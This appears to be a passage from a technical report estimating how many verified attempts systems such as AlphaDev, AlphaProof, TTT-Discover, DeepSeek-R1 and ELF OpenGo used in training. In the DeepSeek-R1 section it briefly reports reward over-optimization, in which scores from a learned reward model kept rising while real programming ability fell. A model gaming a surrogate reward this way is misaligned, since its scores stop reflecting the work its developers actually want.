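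The advantage depended on the starting point. When given a nearly optimal program to edit, AlphaDev-S matched AlphaDev on routines that sort exactly three, four or five items, and used less computation. It fell behind on routines for lists of varying length, where shorter programs aren't reliably faster. Measuring speed after every edit would have taken too long for these routines, so AlphaDev-S minimised program length and timed its correct programs only at the end.

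AlphaDev itself timed very few programs. Like the AlphaTensor variant, it learned to predict speed and used the predictions during search. It ran millions of correctness checks but measured actual speed for less than 0.002% of the programs it generated, which would be fewer than 240 if the percentage refers to the same 12 million. Each timing used 1,000 measurements spread over ten machines, and each measurement ran the routine on 10,000 random inputs.

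The estimation method did much worse when tested on AlphaDev. Training ran for 1 million iterations on up to 16 chip cores, with 1,024 positions per core, so it drew up to 16.4 billion positions. At 63 moves a game, the length of the longest published AlphaDev sorting routine, that implies 260 million programs, more than 20 times the reported maximum of 12 million. Some runs may have used fewer cores, and the reported figure may leave out programs written after the best one appeared. If neither explains the gap, training must have used each position many times. Without AlphaTensor's rule against reusing positions, the estimate of 17 million games for AlphaTensor could have been far too high as well as too low.

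### Training a language model on one open problem

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two later DeepMind systems, use a language model as the generator. The model proposes a program, an evaluator scores it, and the system includes successful programs in later prompts for the model to build on. *CURIO* (2026) points out that this improves the model's prompts but leaves its weights unchanged. Both systems therefore search without distilling, so their program totals measure how many attempts a fixed generator needs, not how many results it takes to train one.

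*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) added the missing training step. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains the model on its own attempts at one open problem. AlphaProof also trains at test time, but on easier variants of the theorem it is trying to prove. TTT-Discover aims for a single record-breaking answer, so the trained model need not be useful for anything else.

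A run has 50 steps. At each step, the system picks eight starting points from its store of earlier solutions, favouring those that scored well or led to good results but also trying neglected ones. The model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, writes 64 attempts, or rollouts, from each starting point. The evaluator scores all 512, and one training update gives extra weight to the very best attempts instead of raising the average. The full run uses 25,600 rollouts on one problem. (One figure caption gives 256,000, a misprint for 50 × 512.) It costs about $500 on a commercial training service, or about two cents per rollout.

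| System | Trains its generator? | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Yes | about 17 million games (estimate) |
| AlphaDev | Yes | up to 12 million programs |
| AlphaDev-S | No | up to 31 trillion programs |
| OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, as run by Yuksekgonul and colleagues | No | 25,600 rollouts |
| ThetaEvolve, a similar system to TTT-Discover | Yes | 33,280 rollouts |
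| TTT-Discover | Yes | 25,600 rollouts |

The last three totals are hundreds of times smaller than AlphaTensor's largely because the language models could already program. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b, and the 25,600 rollouts don't include any verdicts used in that training. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev started with untrained networks. TTT-Discover also started from strong existing programs for two of its problems.

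The Erdős minimum overlap problem, posed in 1955, concerns splitting a set of numbers into two halves, and the goal is to prove the lowest possible upper bound on a constant. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, improving on AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 and the best human result of 0.380927. The best of 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model reached 0.380906, which also beat AlphaEvolve, so much of the gain on this problem came from using a capable model and making many attempts. TTT-Discover set another record on one of two related inequalities and fell short of AlphaEvolve on the other.

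Training mattered more in a competition to write fast GPU code for an operation used in protein-structure prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran versions of the system with and without training, and with and without building on earlier solutions, all with the same number of rollouts. By their own timing, the fastest programs took:

| | Fresh start for every attempt | Building on earlier solutions |
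|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 µs | 2,061 µs |
| Training | 5,274 µs | 1,203 µs |

The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Training made almost no difference when every attempt started afresh, but cut the time by over 40% when the model could build on earlier solutions. Search therefore contributed more, but the system needed both search and training to beat the human entry. These are single runs on one task, and the effect could differ elsewhere.

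The reward in this competition was again a measured runtime, so the researchers ran and timed up to 25,600 programs on real hardware. They used one type of Nvidia GPU for training, and the winning code was also faster than the human entries on three other types. In a second competition, the target was an AMD chip that wasn't available in large numbers, so the researchers trained on Nvidia hardware and hoped the results would carry over. The best programs in that competition were not significantly faster than the top human entry. The substitute hardware may explain this, but the task may also have had less room for improvement.

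Several newer methods try to get better results from a similar budget. With the small model Qwen3-8B, TTT-Discover slightly outperformed ThetaEvolve on both inequalities with 23% fewer rollouts. *CURIO* adds a curiosity reward, because training on the task score alone can narrow the ideas a model tries. On the Erdős problem and a circle-packing task, its programs were more varied than TTT-Discover's at every training stage shown. Variety may help a search avoid dead ends, but it doesn't by itself show that a run needs fewer evaluations.

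TTT-Discover currently requires a score that can improve by small amounts, such as a runtime or a numerical bound. Yuksekgonul and colleagues name tasks with sparse or yes-or-no rewards as the most important direction for future work. As with GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and most attempts at a hard mathematical proof fail.

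## Published counts for formal proof: AlphaProof

AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, learns to prove hard theorems by practising on a very large number of other problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes training it on about 80 million mathematical statements. The paper gives the computing time for most stages but not the total number of proof attempts. The reported training settings suggest between tens of millions and several hundred million attempts, or only a few per statement.

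### Proof as a single-player game

AlphaProof writes in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step of a proof. A proof in Lean is usually a sequence of tactics, small programs that each reduce what remains to be proved. AlphaProof treats proving as a game in which each tactic is a move that loses one point. An attempt ends when nothing remains to be proved or when the search budget runs out.

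As in AlphaZero, one network suggests moves and estimates a position's value. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, and the value it estimates is the number of steps still needed. Some tactics split a goal into several parts that must all be proved. The search favours the part that looks hardest, because the proof fails if any part is left unproved. AlphaProof runs one search per attempt without committing to any step along the way, whereas AlphaZero ran a new search before every move. An attempt with a budget of 250 simulations therefore uses at most 250, however long the proof is.

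When a simulation reaches a new state, the network proposes six tactics. Lean runs each one, rejects those that fail, and works out what remains to be proved after each of the others. An attempt with 250 simulations can therefore call Lean about 1,500 times, and any of those calls might complete the proof, but the attempt counts as one outcome evaluation.

### From 1 million problems to 80 million statements

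Training had four stages. A TPU-day is one TPU chip working for a day. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of about $60 for 27.5 TPU-hours. The costs use that price, which is about $52 per TPU-day.

| Stage | Material | TPU-days | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | not given | not given |
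| Imitating human proofs | 300,000 pairs of a proof state and the tactic a person chose | 10 | $500 |
| Translating problems into Lean | 1 million problems in, 80 million statements out | 100,000 | $5.2 million |
| Main reinforcement learning | the 80 million statements, plus about 3,500 that people had formalized | 80,000 | $4.2 million |

The translation cost assumes the same type of chip as the main training, which Hubert and colleagues don't confirm.

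The first two stages used no outcome evaluations. In pretraining, the network went through its 300 billion tokens about 50 times, learning to predict and reconstruct text. It then learned to imitate the tactics in Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs. This training gave AlphaProof a large head start over AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, so AlphaProof's later count of attempts doesn't show how many it would take to learn mathematics from nothing.

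A theorem prover needs many different statements to work on, and people had formalized far too few in Lean. *STP* (2025), a paper on another prover, cites earlier work showing that expert iteration on a set of problems often stalls while few attempts are succeeding. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean (auto-formalization). Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to start the training. The model then produced many more translations of problems that already had a trusted Lean version, and AlphaProof tried to prove each translation equivalent to the trusted version. Successful translations were added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. These equivalence proofs also used the verifier, but they aren't part of the main training run.

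On a test of 50 Olympiad problems, the finished translator got 60% right on the first try, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. Many of the 80 million statements are probably wrong as translations, but AlphaProof could still train on them. Suppose the original problem is to show that n² ≥ n + 1 for every whole number n from 2 upwards, and the translation drops the condition that n is at least 2. The new statement fails at n = 1, and AlphaProof can prove that it is false. Lean's verdict is correct for the statement as written, even if the translation is wrong. In an RLVR run that compares answers with an answer key, by contrast, an error in the key causes correct answers to be marked wrong.

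Accurate translation does matter for the problems that people want solved. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), experts translated the problems by hand, and their attempts at one combinatorics problem failed throughout the first day.

The 80 million statements average 80 translations per original problem, and many must be near copies, so the effective number of distinct problems is between 1 million and 80 million. Producing the statements took more computing time than the main training did. Outside mathematics, inventing questions may be just as easy, but answering each one could take an experiment.

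### The matchmaker's schedule

A program called the matchmaker decides which statement each machine works on, whether to prove or disprove it, and how long to search. Half of the attempts are disproofs, chosen at random. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives the weights that set each statement's priority:

| Record so far | Weight |
|---|---|
| New, tried only a few times, or solved in some recent attempts but not others | 1 |
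| Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

Most of the effort therefore goes to statements near the limit of what the network can solve, which reduces the attempts wasted on those it can't solve yet.

The first attempt at a statement gets 250 simulations. Each failure multiplies the next budget by 1.17, up to a cap of 16,000, so after *f* failures the budget is

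min(16,000, 250 × 1.17ᶠ).

It takes 27 failures to reach the cap. The simulations used by then add up to

250 × (1.17²⁷ − 1) ÷ 0.17 ≈ 100,000.

Only about 3,700 of these occur in the first eight attempts, after which the statement's priority drops by 90%. If the statement is true, attempts to disprove it can't succeed, so about half of the 27 failures give no information about how hard it is to prove.

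The matchmaker counts failures only among the last *N* results for a statement, and Hubert and colleagues don't give *N*. It is probably at least 27, because with a smaller *N* no statement could reach the cap, and the cap would have no effect.

Failed attempts raise a problem's budget and lower its priority, but the network trains only on the steps of completed proofs and disproofs, mixed with 10% human examples. In AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, every game had a winner and supplied positions for training. AlphaProof therefore made more attempts, perhaps several times more, than its network trained on.

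### How many attempts the main training used

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof proved or disproved "millions of problems" before the competition. Hubert and colleagues report that only a fraction of the statements remained undecided by the end of main training. Each decided statement took at least one attempt, so if most of the 80 million were decided, the run made at least tens of millions of attempts.

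An upper estimate has to be calculated from the computing time and the speed of the search. The trained system solves about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations and 33.2% with two minutes on one chip, so two minutes must allow at least roughly 300 simulations. The solve rate rises slowly with more search, so the extra three percentage points could reflect six times as many simulations, or 1,800. That gives a speed of 150 to 900 simulations a minute per chip.

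The main training used 80,000 TPU-days, or 115 million TPU-minutes, enough for 17 to 100 billion simulations. At 250 simulations per attempt, that is about 70 to 400 million attempts, costing one to six cents each. The true average could be lower than 250, because a search stops when it finds a proof, or higher, because search budgets grow after failures. Searches may also have run faster in training than in testing.

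The network's training settings allow a rough check, using the formula from the AlphaTensor estimate. Training ran for one million steps of 4,096 pairs each, and 90% of those pairs, about 3.7 billion, came from AlphaProof's own proofs. If proofs averaged 10 steps and training used each pair once, the 3.7 billion pairs came from about 370 million successful attempts. If training used each pair 20 times, as the AlphaDev comparison suggests can happen, they came from about 18 million. The average proof length is a guess, so this check supports little more than the order of magnitude.

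The estimates suggest that AlphaProof averaged perhaps one to five attempts per statement, far fewer than systems in earlier sections made at each problem. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games of Go, its only problem, and Sheng and colleagues' language model made about 77 attempts at each of its problems. Taking one AlphaProof statement to the cap would use between 2 and 11 TPU-hours, so the entire run could have done this for at most about 1% of the dataset.

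AlphaProof also used far fewer simulations than the 1.6 trillion in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Each AlphaProof simulation took more computation, because it used a larger network and executed six tactics. At six tactics per simulation, Lean ran roughly 100 to 600 billion tactics during the main training.

### Less search after training

Tests of saved versions of the network from different points in training give the clearest evidence that training replaced search. Hubert and colleagues ran each version on past IMO problems with a range of search budgets. Later versions needed far fewer simulations to reach a given solve rate. With 300 simulations, the final version solved 30% of the problems, a rate that earlier versions did not reach even with vastly more search.

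Training on newly found proofs therefore let later searches find proofs that earlier searches had missed, and those became training material in turn. If the loop had only compressed the first network's search into a faster form, the first network should have reached the same solve rate given enough time. The comparison doesn't show how much each repetition of the loop contributed, or whether fewer attempts would have produced nearly the same network.

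More search still helped the finished system. These are its solve rates on miniF2F (high-school competition problems), 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, and 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

| Method | Average computing time per problem | Approximate cost per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 2 TPU-minutes | 7 cents | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
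| Search alone | 12 TPU-hours | $26 | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | $2,600 | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | $26,000 | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times longer raised the solve rate by 10.5 percentage points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. The cost per problem excludes the main training, which would add about $16,000 per problem if divided among only these 258 IMO problems.

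### Training again for one problem

The last two rows use what Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. When search alone fails on a target problem, AlphaProof creates a new set of training problems around it and repeats its learning loop on them:

1. Gemini writes variants of the target, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. It works from a collection of 791 examples, and a separate program makes systematic changes to the target's assumptions and goals.
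2. Lean discards variants that aren't valid statements. The most promising of the others serve as starting points for further variants, for up to 15 rounds.
3. A copy of the trained network tries to prove or disprove the target and its variants, and learns from its successes.
4. Work on the target and its variants stops once AlphaProof proves the target.

The paper's abstract refers to "millions of related problem variants", but the methods section gives hundreds of thousands of unique variants for each target. The second figure is the right one for a single problem. The millions may be a total across several targets, since the system can train on many at once.

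The matchmaker also raises budgets faster here, starting at 125 simulations and doubling after each failure. The supplement doesn't list a separate cap, but seven doublings of 125 give exactly 16,000, which suggests that the cap from main training still applies. A variant that keeps failing reaches that cap after about 16,000 simulations in total, instead of 100,000.

At the speeds estimated above, 500 TPU-days would allow 110 to 650 million simulations for one target. If attempts averaged 125 simulations, that would be 1 to 5 million attempts. TTT-Discover used 25,600 rollouts on one problem. The comparison is loose, because an AlphaProof attempt is a small search by a specialized network, while a rollout is a long answer from a much larger language model. Even so, developing a specialist for one hard theorem seems to have taken as many verdicts as some whole training runs in Go.

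The 500-TPU-day setting used about 129,000 TPU-days in total on the IMO benchmark, more than the entire main training. It solved about 38 more of the 258 problems than a 12-hour search did. The solve rate rose from 53% to 73% in algebra and from 61% to 76% in number theory, but only from 14% to 20% in combinatorics.

Hubert and colleagues attribute these gains to learning from the variants. No search-only result has the same budget, so the published rates don't show how much of the gains came from learning and how much from the extra computing time. If each doubling of search had kept adding as many points as it did up to 12 hours, search alone would have reached about 56% on the IMO problems and about 53% on the Putnam with 500 TPU-days. Test-time training did only two or three points better. However, search could easily level off long before a thousandfold increase, in which case the benefit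 of training was much larger.

At the 2024 Olympiad, an earlier version of AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems with this method, each after two to three days. With AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers. Because AlphaProof had practised disproofs in main training, it could spend up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate before spending days on a proof. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers on one problem, 98% on another and 7% on the hardest.

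### General language models as provers

Newer systems have overtaken AlphaProof. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam. Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines tree search with informal reasoning, performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO.

Tsoukalas and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested whether a prover still needs AlphaProof's kind of training. Their most elaborate agent combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof and an evolutionary search over partial proofs. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, while AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none. A much simpler agent, in which Gemini drafts a proof and revises it using Lean's error messages, later solved the same nine problems, although it cost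 more on the hardest ones.

That comparison favours Gemini, because Tsoukalas and colleagues picked the nine problems from those that a Gemini-based agent had already solved. But it shows that a general language model can find research-level proofs in Lean without AlphaProof's help. The simple agent's cost of a few hundred dollars per problem excludes Gemini's training, so the number of verdicts behind its proofs depends partly on how developers train reasoning models.

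## Published counts for reasoning-model training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made about 5.3 million attempts at its training problems. AlphaGo Zero played nearly as many games in its three-day run. It started from random moves, whereas R1-Zero started as a language model that could already solve some competition mathematics. The other open runs with enough published detail for a count made between 4 and 15 million attempts. These totals leave out several kinds of attempt, and closed laboratories publish no comparable figures.

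### The accounting identity

The number of rollouts in an RLVR run follows from three settings:

rollouts = training steps × problems per step × rollouts per problem

Each rollout gets one verdict, so this is also the number of outcome evaluations. A second formula shows how often the run returned to the same problems:

passes over the data = problems drawn ÷ distinct problems

Here "problems drawn" means training steps times problems per step. The average number of attempts at each distinct problem is the number of passes times the number of rollouts per problem.

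### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text. They trained it with GRPO for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions and 16 answers to each question, so the run contained

10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 rollouts.

Over the run, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

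A step in this paper is a single update of the model. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and DeepSeek split them at random into 16 batches of 512, one for each of 16 successive updates. The run's 10,400 steps therefore used 650 rounds of answers. Counting 8,192 answers for every step would give a total of 85 million, which is 16 times too many.

According to the paper's supplement, the run used 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, which would cost $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That averages 18 minutes per round and just under four cents per rollout, including the computation for learning from it.

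The number of distinct questions is less certain. The run drew 332,800 questions, counting repeats, which Guo and colleagues describe as 1.6 passes over the data. That implies 208,000 distinct questions and about 26 attempts at each. But the supplement lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions, or 88,000 if its programming total excludes 8,000 bug-fixing problems. A set of that size would mean about four passes and 60 to 67 attempts per question. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set than the supplement lists. The total is 5.3 million attempts either way.

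The verifiers were simple programs that compared a final answer with a reference answer or ran code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check. The supplement lists 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so random guessing would earn a correct mark between an eighth and a quarter of the time. The program checks answers against the key without error, but a correct mark doesn't establish that the reasoning was sound.

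### The later stages of DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek built its public model, DeepSeek-R1, in four further stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable worked answers, many of them rewritten from R1-Zero's correct ones.
2. It ran a first stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
3. It sampled several answers to each of a larger set of problems, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned V3-Base on about 600,000 of these plus about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.
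4. It ran a second stage of reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general requests.

The third stage is close to textbook expert iteration. The supplement breaks the data down by subject.

| Subject | Questions for reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning samples | Evaluator in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 395,285 | Match with a reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | 211,129 | Test cases |
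| Science | 22,000 | 10,124 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10,395 | Match with an option or number |
| General | 66,000 | 177,812 | Learned reward models |

The second stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. It kept most of the first stage's settings, and if those included the batch size of 512 rollouts, the second stage used 870,000 rollouts. Guo and colleagues don't report how many steps the first stage took, but they list R1's training time in the supplement as roughly 80 hours on the same 512 GPUs. At R1-Zero's average pace of 68 seconds a step, 80 hours is enough for about 4,200 steps. Subtracting the second stage's 1,700 leaves about 2,500 steps, or 1.3 million rollouts, for the first stage. The true number could be higher, because R1's answers had a lower length limit than R1-Zero's had late in training, which may have made R1's steps faster.

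R1 also depended on R1-Zero's answers for its first fine-tuning. The whole project used about 8 million rollouts: 5.3 million for R1-Zero, an estimated 2.2 million for R1's own reinforcement learning, and at least 600,000 for the selection of correct answers. The selection probably took considerably more, since DeepSeek discarded every wrong answer. For some problems in the selection, another language model, rather than an exact program, judged whether the answer agreed with the reference.

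For general requests, DeepSeek used learned reward models as surrogates for human judgement. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared four times each. When training against this reward model went on too long, the reward scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming problems. DeepSeek therefore added the general requests only in the last 400 steps, which contained about 205,000 rollouts in total.

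### Open training runs compared

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how results improve with computing power. They used their ScaleRL recipe to train an 8-billion-parameter model and Llama-4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token. They trained both on a public set of 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. In the table, figures in italics are computed or inferred, and the others are stated. The last row is the run by Sheng and colleagues from the first section.

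| Run | Steps | Problems per step | Rollouts per problem | Total rollouts | Distinct problems | Passes | Attempts per distinct problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 32 | 16 | *5.3 million* | *208,000* | 1.6 | *26* |
| ScaleRL, 8B model | 7,400 | *128* | *16* | *15.2 million* | *52,000* | *18* | *290* |
| ScaleRL, Scout | 7,100 | *48* | *16* | *5.5 million* | *52,000* | *6.6* | *105* |
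| Sheng and colleagues | 1,000 | 256 | 16 | *4.1 million* | 53,000 | *4.8* | *77* |

The batch size for the 8B model is probably 2,048 rollouts, although Khatri and colleagues give it as 2,048 prompts. They also describe their larger batches as 2.5 times the usual size, which is 768 rollouts (48 problems with 16 rollouts each). If the batch were 2,048 prompts with 16 rollouts each, the run would total 242 million rollouts.

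The computing time supports a total of 15.2 million rollouts for the 8B run, rather than 242 million. That run took 100,000 GPU-hours, which is 24 GPU-seconds per rollout at the lower total but only 1.5 at the higher one. The Scout run took 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 33 GPU-seconds per rollout if it used the usual batch. The higher total would therefore make the 8B run more than 20 times faster per rollout than the Scout run, which is unlikely for a model half the size.

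The same ambiguity affects ProRL, an earlier run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues describe it as about 2,000 steps with a batch size of 64, using 16,000 GPU-hours. If 64 is the number of rollouts per step, the run had only about 128,000 rollouts, and each took about 450 GPU-seconds, which is implausibly long. If 64 is the number of problems, with 16 rollouts each, the run had about 2 million rollouts.

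As in the board games, the totals depend on when the developers chose to stop. Khatri and colleagues fit each run's success rate *R* on held-out problems with the curve

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)

where *R₀* is the starting rate, *A* is the ceiling the run approaches, *C* is the computing time so far, and *C_mid* is the time at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. The exponent *B* sets how sharply the curve rises, and was about 2 for ScaleRL. With that value, a run makes 90% of its possible gain by three times *C_mid*, and 98% by seven times. If the number of rollouts grows in step with computing time, the last eight percentage points take more rollouts than the first 90. A developer paying for each verdict would probably stop much earlier.

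### Fewer rounds with larger batches

At one round a week, R1-Zero's 650 rounds would take 12.5 years. ScaleRL has no clear rounds, because the model keeps generating answers while training continues. Its training can run at most eight updates ahead of the generator, so 7,400 updates would involve at least 925 successive waits, or nearly 18 years at a week each. Khatri and colleagues found that a limit of eight updates worked best among those they tried. A model can therefore learn from slightly outdated attempts, which would help a laboratory with slow tests.

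Larger batches could further reduce the number of waits. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), doubling the batch without changing the learning rate (the size of each update) increased the rollouts needed to reach a target by 67%, so the number of updates would fall by only about 17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size kept progress per rollout about the same, so doubling the batch would roughly halve the number of updates without requiring more rollouts.

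This can't continue indefinitely, because enlarging the batch eventually adds little to each update. Khatri and colleagues also found that training with larger batches progressed more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. Within limits, a laboratory that can run many tests in parallel could make up for slow results, though it would still need millions of tests to match these runs.

### Agents that use software

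All of these runs train mainly on questions with short answers that a program can check almost at once. An agent that edits a spreadsheet or fixes a bug in a large codebase has to take many actions, and the verifier may have to run a long series of tests, which can take minutes. Guo and colleagues say that slow evaluation kept them from using large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering. As a result, R1 improved on DeepSeek-V3 by only 7 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 41 points on the AIME.

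In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built training tasks for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Each task needs an instruction, a starting state for the software, and a program that inspects the final state and gives a score between 0 and 1. An expert needs hours to write one by hand, so the researchers had AI agents write them. One agent set up the starting state and an example of the finished task, and a second wrote the scoring program without seeing the first agent's code. This produced 32,112 verified tasks, and the researchers used 10,858 of them for reinforcement learning. At 16 rollouts per task, one pass through those tasks would take about 174,000 rollouts, a small fraction of the mathematics totals.

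Training raised the larger of Wang and colleagues' two models from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer tasks. But the model already had considerable ability, and the researchers first prepared both models with 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the gain doesn't come only from the models' own rollouts.

Most of the training environments were imitations, because real websites require logins, limit how often a program can visit, and can't be reset to the same state for every attempt. Wang and colleagues built 94 mock web applications, which are surrogates in the sense used here. The trained models also improved on WebArena, a separate test of web browsing, but by less than on the surrogates. The larger model's score rose from 54.0% to 56.0%.

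Longer rollouts also lengthen training. If an agent takes 50 actions of ten seconds each, an attempt lasts about eight minutes. On 512 virtual machines, a round of 8,192 attempts would take a little over two hours, and 650 rounds would take two months, compared with eight days for R1-Zero.

### The cost of finding suitable problems

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, call the share of problems with mixed results, the only ones GRPO learns from, the effective prompt ratio. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards all the other problems and keeps sampling new ones until the batch is full. For such a run, the number of attempts is

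rollouts generated = steps × problems per step × rollouts per problem ÷ effective prompt ratio

If 40% of problems gave mixed results, filling a batch of 256 would take attempts at 640 problems. At 16 attempts each, that is 10,240 rollouts, not the 4,096 that the published batch size would suggest. ScaleRL also drops problems with uniform results but doesn't replace them, so its batch size includes the attempts at dropped problems. Two runs can therefore have the same published batch size even though one uses two or three times as many verdicts.

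Developers have several ways to reduce this waste. ScaleRL permanently removes any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time, since a problem that has become easy usually stays easy. Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 programs that generate problems and make them harder once the model gets 90% of the current level right. In their tests, this kept more problems within the useful range than any fixed difficulty level did.

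They then applied the method to a model that was no longer improving much on its original data. Its average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points when they continued the original training with over three times the computing time. The new problems differed in type as well as difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the adjustment itself contributed.

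Supplying the problems also takes money and compute. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. All of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 GPU-hours, though the chips may not be comparable. Wang and colleagues had a strong model attempt each of their 32,112 computer tasks to confirm that it was solvable, which took at least one further rollout per task.

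In mathematics, finding out that a problem is too easy costs a few cents. When every attempt is an experiment, screening problems uses up experiments that could have gone to training. A laboratory could use a surrogate model to predict which experiments are worth running, but the screening would only be as good as the model's predictions.

### Other attempts outside the totals

Measuring progress also takes rollouts. Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues tested the model on the 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. Over 7,400 steps, these tests added about 1.2 million rollouts, or 8% of the training total. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, at least four times as much as the largest run, because they tried many settings first. DeepSeek also ran preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Its 5.3 million rollouts and published cost exclude those experiments.

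The most important omission is what the model could already do before training. At its initial AIME success rate of 15.6%, 16 attempts at a typical problem would include at least one correct answer 93% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true share was probably lower. If the model had started out solving only one attempt in 10,000, fewer than 0.2% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained a correct answer. At that rate, only about 530 of R1-Zero's 332,800 groups would have given it anything to learn from.

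R1-Zero's starting ability came from training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a large amount of written-out reasoning. According to the supplement, some of the web pages in that text contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have benefited indirectly from verdicts used in OpenAI's training. A new field of experimental science may have much less text of this kind.

A better starting model also seems to reduce the number of rollouts. Scout passed the 8B model's performance using a sixth of the computing time. At the speeds estimated above, that is about 1.8 million rollouts instead of 15.2 million. The batch sizes probably differed too, so the starting model may not explain the whole difference.

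For closed laboratories, the only public figures are ratios. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Converting either ratio to a count requires a starting figure. Even with one, ten times the compute need not mean ten times as many rollouts, since much of it may go into longer answers or larger models.

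## Reruns that reached similar play with fewer games

KataGo, an open-source Go program, reached superhuman play in 2019 with about a fiftieth of the computing time used by Facebook's earlier rerun of AlphaZero. It played 4.2 million games, about a fifth of Facebook's 20 million but only 14% fewer than AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. Later teams have cut the computation in this kind of training much more than the number of games. Some of their methods save computation by playing more games with less search in each.

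### ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero

Few outsiders tried to copy the original AlphaGo, which learned from hundreds of thousands of games by strong human players. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) describes how groups quickly formed to reproduce AlphaGo Zero after it succeeded with self-play alone.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's version, which largely followed AlphaZero's training procedure but used AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 search simulations per move and 2,048 positions per training step. The run took 16 days on 2,000 GPUs and produced about 20 million games. At the reported speed of roughly one move per second on each GPU, it would have played about 2.8 billion moves, or about 140 per game, using about 4.4 trillion simulations.

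An earlier prototype achieved Facebook's best-known result, 20 wins in 20 games against four leading professionals. The team changed the prototype's code during training and doesn't report how many games it played in training. Facebook used the 20 million games to train a later model, which beat the prototype 60% of the time, according to Facebook AI (2019).

About half of the 20 million games may have been unnecessary. Tian and colleagues consider the model superhuman after nine days, or about 11 million games if the pace was steady. They also suggest, based on the model's win rates during training, that half as many training steps could have given similar strength, but they didn't test this with a shorter run.

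They found a limit on how much training each game could support. Their run generated about 13 games per training step, and learning suffered when the ratio fell well below 10, probably because the network overfitted to the games it had. The limit isn't universal, since AlphaGo Zero succeeded with 7 games per step of the same size. Still, the limit means a laboratory can't make up for scarce results simply by training on them more often.

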